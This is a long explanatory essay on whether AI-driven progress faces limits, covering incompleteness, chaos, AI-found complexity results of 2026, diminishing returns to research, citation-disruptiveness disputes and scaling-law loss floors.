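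Such results rely on a small machine that checks every possible proof from the axioms and halts only if it finds a contradiction. Anyone who knew the Busy Beaver number for machines of that size could run the machine for that many steps and, if it was still running, conclude that the axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that consistent axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove the value of that number either. The first value they can't prove is somewhere between BB(6) and BB(230).

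These theorems rule out a program that answers every mathematical question or predicts what every other program will do. Designing a better chip or training a better model doesn't require such a program. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that the theorems show people can do mathematics that machines can't, because a mathematician can see that Gödel's statement is true while a machine restricted to the axioms can't prove it. But the mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too.

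### Chaos and the weather

Chaos limits forecasting because small differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation with 0.506 in place of 0.506127 and got completely different weather a couple of simulated months later.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and forecasters make their measurements 1,000 times more accurate. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after 20 days the new forecast is about as far off as the old one was at the start. The forecasters have gained about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones would gain them about 40. Real forecasts may face a stricter limit. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms, so that even near-perfect measurements would leave daily forecasts useless after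 two or three weeks.

A more intelligent forecaster can't get around the limit chaos puts on prediction, because the measurements don't contain the information it would need. It could still predict averages, such as July being warmer than January, and make the best use of the measurements it had. Chaos limits a few abilities regardless of intelligence. That is a good reason to doubt stories in which a superhuman AI foresees everything, but it doesn't suggest that the AI would stop getting better at programming.

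### Limits that nobody had proved

Proving that a problem has no fast solution is hard because the proof has to rule out every possible fast method. The most famous open question in complexity theory, P versus NP, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Lance Fortnow explains in the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that proving the answer is no would require showing that a neural network fails on certain problems whatever its adjustable numbers are, and that infinitely many other efficient algorithms fail too.

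Since proofs are scarce, computer scientists often assume a limit and work out what follows from it. One such assumption concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. For example, a host has *n* possible guests and a set of three-part rules, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl", and wants to know whether any guest list obeys every rule. Trying all the lists takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra guest doubles the work. With the best methods known before 2026, each extra guest multiplied the work by about 1.31. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), that no method can bring this multiplier below some fixed number greater than 1.

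In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow gives the details in the series of posts headed by Computational Complexity's *A More Impressive Use of AI than Proving the Unique Game Conjecture* (2026). The number of steps in the model's algorithm grows roughly as 2 to the power *n* log log *n* / √log *n*. As *n* increases, the fraction log log *n* / √log *n* falls towards zero, and the multiplier for each extra guest falls towards 1. Anthropic's model reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

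The multiplier falls extremely slowly. If the constant that the formula leaves out is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new algorithm becomes faster than the older ones at about 10¹⁶⁸ guests, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI said in a statement carried by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* that the result reopens the question of how fast such tasks could become, but that practical gains would take a lot more research. Fortnow says the algorithm "will never beat CDCL", the method that working 3-SAT programs use. The algorithm also gives nothing new for many related problems, such as finding a salesman's shortest route, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables.

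Two years earlier, Gasarch had drafted his reasons for believing ETH and two similar conjectures, but he published the draft only after all three had been disproved. In it, he noted that many people had looked for faster methods without success, and conceded that this "is not mathematical evidence". Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed ETH. Fortnow points out that those papers' conclusions have lost their support but may still be true.

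At least one prominent researcher, Ryan Williams of MIT, had dissented. He wrote in the slides of an old talk, *On the Strong Exponential*, that he believed a stronger version of the hypothesis was false and that this was a minority opinion. He told the news agency AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret*.

The table lists this result with others from the same autumn, as Computational Complexity and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) report them. The formulas give the approximate number of steps, ignoring constant factors.

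| Task | What most experts expected | What AI systems found |
|---|---|---|
| Solve 3-SAT with *n* variables | A fixed multiplier per variable | The multiplier sinks towards 1 |
| Find three of *n* numbers that add up to zero | *n*² is the best possible | *n*^1.9992 is enough |
| Find the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places | *n*³ is the best possible | *n*^2.9995 is enough |
| Multiply two *n*-bit whole numbers | *n* log *n* is the best possible | Very slightly less is enough |
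| Multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers | Something close to *n*² would be enough | *n*^2.25 is enough, and circuits that do only arithmetic can't do better |

People can easily mistake a presumed limit for a proved one, as the multiplication of whole numbers shows. The method children learn multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about 10¹⁸ steps for numbers a billion bits long. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method takes about *n* log *n* steps, or 30 billion for the same numbers. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that fast. *Die schnellste Art zu multiplizieren*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, wrongly reported that they had also proved that no method could be faster.

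OpenAI's model then beat *n* log *n* by reducing the logarithm's exponent from 1 to 1 − 2⁻⁸². Others have since improved the 2⁻⁸² to about 2⁻¹⁴. Even with that improvement, the method saves about one step in 6,000 on billion-bit numbers, and only if it adds no steps elsewhere. A commentator quoted in Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) still thought the model's result was probably the most shocking of the hundreds that OpenAI released that day, because so few people would have predicted that anyone could beat the old bound.

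These cases show that many failed attempts at a problem are evidence about the people and methods that failed, and that this evidence counts for less once a stronger method arrives. They don't show that presumed limits usually turn out to be wrong, since OpenAI's model solved roughly a tenth of the about 4,000 open problems it attempted for that release. In several of the cases above, the improvement is also too small to have mattered to an engineer who believed in the old limit.

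### Limits that AI proved

In November 2026 AI systems also proved that some things are impossible. The best-known case involves two calculations that look almost the same. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids follow the same pattern. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the formula for a 13-by-13 grid has more than six billion terms. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that needs fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions for that grid. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

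In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists, a statement written as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that he was right. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. Ignoring a constant, the number of steps is at least *n* raised to the cube root of log *n*. That power is 3 when *n* is 2²⁷ and 10 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and it keeps rising. Part of the proof uses diagonalization, the kind of argument Turing used with his contrary program.

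A cleverer algorithm could refute ETH but not this limit, which assumes that the computation consists of additions and multiplications. Fortnow warns that ordinary computers, which can work on single bits, may be much more powerful, and that P versus NP therefore remains open. He expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Root.cz reports that after the November results, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off. Fortnow bases his doubt on the lack of any technique that covers the full power of computation, but he admits that in 2022 he did not foresee AI finding proofs within five years.

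The limit most relevant to machine learning is on how fast matrices, or grids of numbers, can be multiplied, because AI models spend most of their computation multiplying them. The textbook method takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.807 in 1969, and by August 2026 it had fallen to 2.371. OpenAI's model cut it to 2.25 in October, and in November proved that no circuit restricted to arithmetic could do better. Gasarch had thought 2.25 might be the best possible exponent, but it had never occurred to him that somebody might prove it.

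For grids with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 reduces the count from a trillion to a billion, again ignoring constant factors. Those factors are so large that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. So machine learning now has a proved limit on its most common operation, but the methods engineers use are far from reaching it. Engineers can also avoid the limit, since a model can get by with approximate multiplication or fewer multiplications.

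### Limits of the human mind

In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told a congress of German scientists that they would never explain what matter and force are, or how matter produces even the simplest sensation. He put it in Latin as *ignoramus et ignorabimus*, "we do not know and we will not know". He argued that even an intellect that knew the position and motion of every atom could not work out from the atoms of someone's brain why that person felt pain. If he was right, a superhuman machine would have the same limit.

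Confident claims about what people can or cannot know have a poor record. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of, and within 25 years Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to find out from starlight. In 1930 the mathematician David Hilbert rejected du Bois-Reymond's slogan with one of his own, "We must know, we will know". Gödel had announced his incompleteness theorem in the same city the day before. Nobody has yet explained sensation, which gives du Bois-Reymond some support, but 150 years of failure is again evidence only about the methods people have tried.

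The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) placed the limit in the mind rather than in nature. He calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of that thing. A monkey's mind is closed to the electron, though electrons are ordinary. He thinks the human mind is closed in the same way to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People can observe consciousness by introspection and the brain with their senses, but neither method lets them observe both. He argues that theories built on what they perceive in the brain only introduce more things of the same physical kind.

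The last step is the weakest. Physicists started from what they could see and arrived at curved spacetime and quantum fields, which are nothing like it. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, also objected to the comparison with animals. He argued that a monkey can't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to debate it. This weakens the analogy, but people could understand a question and still be unable to understand its answer.

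Martin Rees applies the idea to science as a whole. He expects science to stop advancing at some point, either because people have finished a subject or because they have reached the limit of what their brains can grasp. He thinks some concepts essential to understanding reality might be as far beyond people as the theory of evolution is beyond a monkey. He considers complexity the greater obstacle, and points out that a black hole is simpler to describe than a forest. But he thinks machines might go further than people can.

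Deutsch replies that human understanding is universal. Any computer with enough memory and time can carry out any computation that another computer can. He argues that a brain is such a computer, and that a person with pencil and paper could follow any chain of reasoning that a machine could. On this view, people fall short of machines in speed and memory but can make up for both with tools.

The reply assumes that following every step is the same as understanding. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was proved in November 2026, runs to 17 million lines. A person who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read it, and could check every line without learning why the hypothesis is true. Deutsch can answer that somebody will find a shorter explanation. This often happens, but universality doesn't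 guarantee it in any given case. An explanation that takes 10,000 years to absorb is out of reach for someone with one lifetime, even if it is understandable in principle.

The results of 2026 allow at least a rough test of Rees's suggestion about machines, and in two cases a machine clearly went further than people had. Levent Alpöge, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, wrote in a letter reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He had found the right setting for the problem, and the model then took steps that left him in awe. The computer scientist Henry Yuen describes a similar experience in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, where OpenAI's model started from his own 2016 theorem and went past the point where his strategy stopped working.

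The clearest evidence on whether people can follow AI's results comes from the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it since about 2009. On the night OpenAI released its proof, she described the central construction to Aaronson, her husband, as "some alien craziness". Within four weeks, after studying it with colleagues and an AI model, she was giving talks on how the proof works. Ryan O'Donnell took only two days to post a simpler refutation of ETH.

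So far this fits Deutsch better than Rees, because people have been slower than the machines but not shut out. The test is lenient, though, because human mathematicians posed every one of these problems in concepts they already had. The closure that Rees and McGinn describe would show up in questions that no person thinks to ask. A machine could reach those questions only if it could form its own concepts, which the abstraction barrier described by Genewein and colleagues might prevent.

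### Results that nobody understands

Mathematicians can now accept a proof before anyone has understood it, because a program called Lean can check every logical step of a proof written in its own formal language. Aaronson presumes that any Lean-backed proof from the big AI companies is correct, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). When OpenAI released its proofs on 6 October, he wrote that apparently almost none of them were yet understood by any human. Do such results count as scientific progress?

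Impagliazzo, whose hypothesis an AI disproved, told AFP that he would have much preferred a human discoverer, because people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led them there, which is often worth more than the solution. Aaronson argues more practically that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them for other things, some of them useful. He makes an exception for anyone happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Fortnow comes close to this view. He says that people read proofs mostly to learn techniques for proving new theorems, and that anyone with a related conjecture can now ask ChatGPT to prove it from the old proof.

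One discovery suggests the kind of result that could be missed. OpenAI's November paper on multiplying matrices used, as an intermediate step, a lower limit on the size of any circuit that checks a list for duplicates. Theorists had wanted a limit of this kind since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced it, and according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, it came to light only because Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the paper. A well-instructed AI reader might have noticed it too, but the proof was of no use to computer scientists until someone did.

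If the purpose of science is to explain the world to people, a theorem that nobody understands is unfinished work. It can still be just as useful for building better systems, since an algorithm runs just as fast whether or not anyone knows why it works. Machine learning has advanced largely without that understanding. Fortnow remarks that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do", yet engineers have made them more powerful every year. A limit on human understanding is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to stop improving. It would matter more for trusting what the systems find, because there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean outside mathematics. For example, people who couldn't follow a machine's theory of ageing would have to judge it by whether the treatments based on it worked.

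## Slowing down without stopping

Science could have endless answerable questions and still make almost no progress in a given year. This would happen if each discovery took more work than the one before. Economists test for this by comparing the research effort that goes into a technology with the resulting improvement.

The best-known comparison comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). For each technology, the paper defines research productivity as yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a highly educated worker.

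The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace, roughly 35 percent a year, held for about half a century, but maintaining it took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Yields of the main US crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

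The research effort behind each newly approved drug rose about fivefold between 1970 and 2014. Cancer research at first became more productive, reaching more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial in the mid-1980s. By 2006 that figure had fallen to just over one. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed.

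The figure for the whole economy could arise without research getting harder, if researchers now work on many more products with about as many people on each as before. Bloom and colleagues looked at individual products to rule this out. Matt Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews their evidence alongside other work and finds that improvements take increasing research effort in varied fields.

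The result depends on counting progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the work, questions that benchmark. If progress is counted in transistors instead, research productivity in chips rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, measured by how many transistors each researcher added to a chip per year.

### Harder to find or harder to sell

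Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them directly. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives an example of how this could go wrong. If plant breeders produced better seeds every year but farmers were too cautious to buy them, crop yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to count ideas more directly by matching US patents to the firms that own them. Patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly traded firms, but those firms own a shrinking share of patents. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its R&D tended to produce about 20 percent more patents than before, and by the 2010s it tended to produce about 40 percent more.

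Companies can patent trivial ideas, so Fort and colleagues repeated the analysis with breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. These also rose relative to R&D, to about three times the 1977 level per dollar according to Asterisk. The stock market, however, values the average patent less than it used to. Asterisk attributes this to markets in which productive firms struggle to take customers from unproductive ones. That is possible, but the average patent could also contain less of value, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the others might be the ones getting harder to find.

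The market explanation works better for crops than for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on whether customers adopt it. AI capability is similar, since researchers measure it on the model itself. Weak markets could reduce funding for the next model without lowering the current model's scores.

### The research equation

Economists usually describe the relationship between research and progress with this equation:

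dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. *L* is research labour. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive research is overall. λ (lambda) describes how well the efforts of different researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while a smaller λ means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

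The economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990 that β is 0, which means that a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth forever and that more researchers should produce faster growth. But the number of US researchers had risen steeply while growth stayed at around 2 percent a year, so in 1995 Charles Jones proposed a β above 0. With β between 0 and 1, a fixed number of researchers makes bigger absolute gains every year but smaller percentage gains. If β is more than 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

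Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3 for the US economy. Suppose the number of researchers stays constant, and choose the unit of time so that d*A*/dt = 1/(3*A*²). Then *A*³ rises by 1 in each unit of time. If *A* starts at 1, it reaches 2 when *A*³ reaches 8, which takes 7 units. It reaches 4 when *A*³ reaches 64, which takes another 56, and the next doubling takes 448. *A* has no ceiling, because *A*³ keeps rising forever, but each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

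The table repeats this calculation for other values of β, with λ at 1 and a first doubling that always takes 7 years.

| β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | Researchers needed to keep every doubling at 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 7 years | The same number throughout |
| 0.2 | 8 years | 9 years | 24 years | 15 percent more for each doubling |
| 1 | 14 years | 28 years | 3,584 years | Twice as many for each doubling |
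| 3 | 56 years | 448 years | About 940 million years | Eight times as many for each doubling |

Chips are the most quoted example of ideas getting harder to find, but also one of the mildest, with an estimate of only about 0.2. The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more researchers than the last.

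A growing number of researchers can offset any fixed β. If β is 3 and λ is 1, technology can grow forever at a third of the growth rate of the number of researchers. The number of human researchers can't grow forever, which is one reason forecasters care whether AI systems can supply the labour in *L*.

Fort and colleagues fairly object that economists use the equation as if β were constant, even though Bloom and colleagues calculate a separate β for each industry and period, which lets them match any past record. It is therefore risky to use a β from the US economy, or from chips, to predict machine learning.

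### Why later discoveries might cost more

A simple explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. In *Part 4* (2015), an essay on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Owen Cotton-Barratt applies this to any field of many unrelated problems. Imagine a field with ten problems that cost about $1,000 each to solve, ten that cost about $10,000, ten that cost about $100,000, and so on. If researchers start with the cheapest, they solve about ten more problems each time their total spending grows tenfold. They never run out of problems, but on a constant yearly budget they solve fewer and fewer each year.

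Rescher found the same curve in the growth of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his law of diminishing returns is that knowledge grows as the logarithm of information, so a new piece of information adds less the more people already have. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher names the law after the historian Edward Gibbon. With logarithms to base 10, a library of 1,000 documents contains 3 units of knowledge. Doubling that to 6 units takes a million documents, and doubling it again to 12 takes a trillion. So if information grows exponentially, knowledge grows only linearly. If scientists instead produce the same amount of information every year, each extra unit of knowledge takes about ten times as long as the one before.

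This implies a much sharper slowdown than the equation with β at 3, where each doubling takes eight times as much effort as the last. It is also harder to test, because somebody has to decide which information counts as knowledge. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tests it on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and confirms it, except in the early phases of each discipline. Machine learning in its present form could still be in such a phase.

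Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, looks for the cause of the slowdown in how much researchers have to learn. He argues that as knowledge accumulates, it takes longer to learn enough to add to it. Researchers can spend more years learning, which leaves fewer for inventing, or they can learn a narrower subject and depend on a team for the rest.

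US patents show signs of both. Jones found the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors through a public-records website and calculated that the age at first invention was rising by 0.66 years per decade, though he warns that they are not a random sample. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to change fields from one patent to the next.

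Fields with more accumulated knowledge have larger teams and narrower specialists, but people in those fields don't make their first invention any later. Jones explains this by career choice. People would avoid a field that required longer training for the same income, so inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge learn a narrower subject in the same number of years.

In growth figures, the burden of knowledge looks much like a shortage of easy discoveries, as Jones himself notes. Because operators can copy a trained model, AI systems doing research would avoid much of the burden of knowledge, but they would still face any shortage of easy discoveries.

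### Whether research has become less disruptive

Citations have produced a separate argument that science is slowing down. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that both had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They scored each work with the CD index, which depends on what later authors cite:

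CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

*F* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. If 8 later works cite only the paper, 2 cite it along with its references and 10 cite only the references, the score is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. The assumption is that a disruptive paper makes older work irrelevant, so later authors stop citing the older work. In the physical sciences, the average score fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about 0 in 2010.

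Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with the maximum score of 1 off the graphs, though the averages still included them. A paper with no recorded references gets a score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because *B* and *R* are then both 0. Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references that the databases had failed to record. Older entries have more of these gaps. When the researchers removed every work with the maximum score, the decline for papers almost vanished and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

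Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' sample of papers came from a different database, SciSciNet. Of the 48 sampled papers that also appear in Web of Science, the original study's main source, 45 had their references properly recorded there. They also found that a fifth of the matched SciSciNet data was not research. It included obituaries, book reviews, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, which no one would expect to have references. Using the critics' own statistical model on the Web of Science data, they still found a decline in disruptiveness of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's.

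The two sides also disagree about a test with shuffled citations. Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references, and found nearly the same decline as in the real data. Park and colleagues answer that the shuffling preserves *R*, so the two curves are bound to look alike. Without *R* in the formula, only the real citations show a decline.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. By then Holst and colleagues had changed their title to say that the errors "can partially drive" the decline, but the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of them work, announced that almost the entire decline disappears. INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that the finding had survived. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* leaves the question open.

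Other critics think the index would fall even with perfect data. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) points out that reference lists have grown longer. A paper with 50 references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with 10, which raises *B* and *R* and lowers the score. For patents, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) traces part of the decline to missing citations. When those are restored, disruptiveness rises in several fields.

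The steep fall in the original graphs was probably mostly an artefact. The drop of 0.082 that Park and colleagues now defend is far smaller than the original drop of 0.36 in the physical sciences, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the newer figure also adjusts for changes in citation habits. The average can also fall even as the number of breakthroughs rises. If 5 percent of 100,000 papers are disruptive in one year and 1 percent of 2 million are in a later year, the number of disruptive papers has risen from 5,000 to 20,000. Park and colleagues themselves cite several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young fields, including AI.

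### Exponential effort for linear progress

In *The Singularity is not coming*, François Chollet (2012) argued that exponentially growing resources have produced only linear progress. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, and computers became a million times faster between 1960 and 2012. Yet people did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and many of the best algorithms dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Chollet, an AI researcher, thought his own field had also made slow, linear progress since the 1950s.

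To explain this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, randomly assigning each an impact and the effort it requires, between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the remaining discoveries that gave them the most total impact. Averaged over 100 trials, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet described this as exponential decline and concluded that exponentially growing resources only just compensate for it. He expected a self-improving AI to slow down for the same reason.

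The decline in the simulation is not quite exponential. An exponential decline removes the same share at every step, but here the second researcher achieves 61 percent less than the first, and the third only 21 percent less than the second. More importantly, the simulation contains a fixed number of discoveries, so progress in it must eventually end. Chollet admits that an infinite supply of discoveries would make progress proportional to effort. He also considers paradigm shifts, which open up new discoveries, but assumes that the number of shifts is finite too. Someone who believes that science has no natural stopping point would reject these assumptions.

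Whether growth looks linear depends on the scale, as with Chalmers's intelligence explosion. Under Moore's law, transistor counts rise exponentially, but the number of doublings rises linearly. Chollet measures progress in physics by his impression of how much better people understand it, and nobody has a scale that defines what 50 times better would be. His warning that inputs can grow much faster than results is fair, but he can't establish the shape of the curve without an agreed measure of results.

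### Whether AI breakthroughs use up ideas

Chollet published his essay in August 2012. That autumn AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, won a major competition by a wide margin and drew researchers towards the methods behind today's AI. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) studies 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It examines three breakthroughs, the first of which is AlexNet. The others are the Transformer, the 2017 network design that most language models rely on, and large language models themselves.

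Lu and colleagues think breakthroughs combine ideas that the current approach hasn't yet absorbed. Neural networks were such an idea, since a minority worked on them for decades while most of the field had given up on them. If everyone now joins the winning approach, there may be too few outside ideas left to produce its successor. The usual research equation leaves this out because it includes the number of researchers but not whether they are all working on the same thing. A lower λ could represent the problem, since people who crowd into one area are more likely to duplicate each other's work.

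A study of 36 years of computer science papers found that attention has narrowed. The researchers took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated how unevenly the keywords were distributed each year, on a scale where 0 means all are equally common and values near 1 mean a few account for nearly everything. The score stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 to over 55 percent in the same period. Over the full 36 years, 54 percent of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI, mostly by people in mid-career.

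Lu and colleagues track ideas by treating each noun in the abstracts as an idea. An idea counts as active once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The number of active ideas rises after each breakthrough, levels off at a higher limit than before, and then falls below that limit. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. It seems to have begun even earlier after large language models, though Lu and colleagues say there are too few years of data to be sure. They found a similar cycle in structural biology.

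Three breakthroughs are little evidence of a trend, particularly when one of the cycles is incomplete. The most recent years are also the hardest to measure, because an idea needs a second year of papers before it counts. The measure is also rough. If researchers who once used a dozen names for related methods settle on one, the number of nouns falls without any loss of ideas. AI companies also keep many of their methods secret, so an idea can be widely used inside them without appearing in abstracts. Even on this measure, AI has done better than the rest of computer science, with more new ideas and fewer dead ones. In other subfields, the rate of new ideas has fallen below its pre-2012 level.

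The narrowing that Lu and colleagues describe coincided with very fast improvement in what AI models can do, which they did not measure. In 2017 the Transformer was a new method for translating sentences, and by 2025 models based on it were writing software. Concentration may even have helped, because thousands of people improving one design can find its good variations quickly. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they worry about what happens when that design can't be improved much further and researchers need a different one. If they are right, progress in AI would then stall for lack of ideas. Their data can't show how far away that point is, because counting the nouns in circulation doesn't measure how much more capability the current design can provide.

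## Whether prediction error reaches a floor

Researchers have one formula for progress in machine learning that includes an end point. It is the scaling law for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token (a word or word fragment). The usual form is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *A* and α (alpha) determine how much error comes from the model's limited size and how fast that error shrinks as the model grows. *B* and β (beta) do the same for limited data. (*A* and β here are unrelated to those in the research equation.) *E* is the loss floor. If engineers kept enlarging both the model and its training data, the last two terms, which together are the removable loss, would shrink towards zero and the loss would approach *E*.

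### Why the floor is there

Suppose a text records the tosses of a bent coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. The best possible predictor gives heads a probability of 0.9 every time, and its loss averages 0.33. This figure uses natural logarithms, as papers on scaling usually do, so a token with a predicted probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 instead of 1 bit. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.99 does worse, with an average loss of 0.47, because its loss is so large whenever the coin lands tails. More compute can't bring the average loss below 0.33, since the earlier tosses contain no information about the next one.

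Ordinary text contains both highly predictable elements and nearly random ones. In a computer program, a closing bracket is often easy to predict, but the programmer may have chosen almost arbitrarily between "total" and "sum" as a variable name. Even a perfect predictor, which would assign each name its exact probability, would often be wrong about which one the programmer chose.

The floor depends on what information the predictor has. A model that also had the programmer's earlier files as input would predict the name more accurately, so more context can lower the floor somewhat.

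Other tokens are hard to predict even though they aren't random. For example, a document might give the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product, which is far harder than the multiplication the writer did. These tokens add nothing to the floor, because the product determines them, but a practical model may never get them right. The lowest loss that any real model reaches could therefore be well above *E*.

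### What the early scaling papers found

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported that loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, data or compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute, the power was about −0.05. If the removable part of the loss follows that power, ten times as much compute removes only 11 percent of it, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute (2²⁰). At the recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, a millionfold increase in compute takes ten years.

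The 2020 formula had no floor, although Kaplan and his colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the version with *E*. They estimated the floor at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With these values, the removable loss falls as compute to the power −0.15 if engineers divide compute optimally between model size and data. Halving it takes about 90 times as much compute, or a little over three years if compute grows fourfold a year.

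DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By the 2022 formula, its removable loss was 0.30, of which 0.25 came from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula puts its total removable loss at 0.25.

However, Hoffmann and colleagues inferred the floor of 1.69 by extending a curve past every model they had trained; nobody had observed a loss of 1.69. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they read off one of the paper's graphs and got a floor of 1.82. Estimates of a loss floor can easily change this much without any new experiment. The new fit reduces Chinchilla's removable loss from 0.25 to 0.16, by more than a third.

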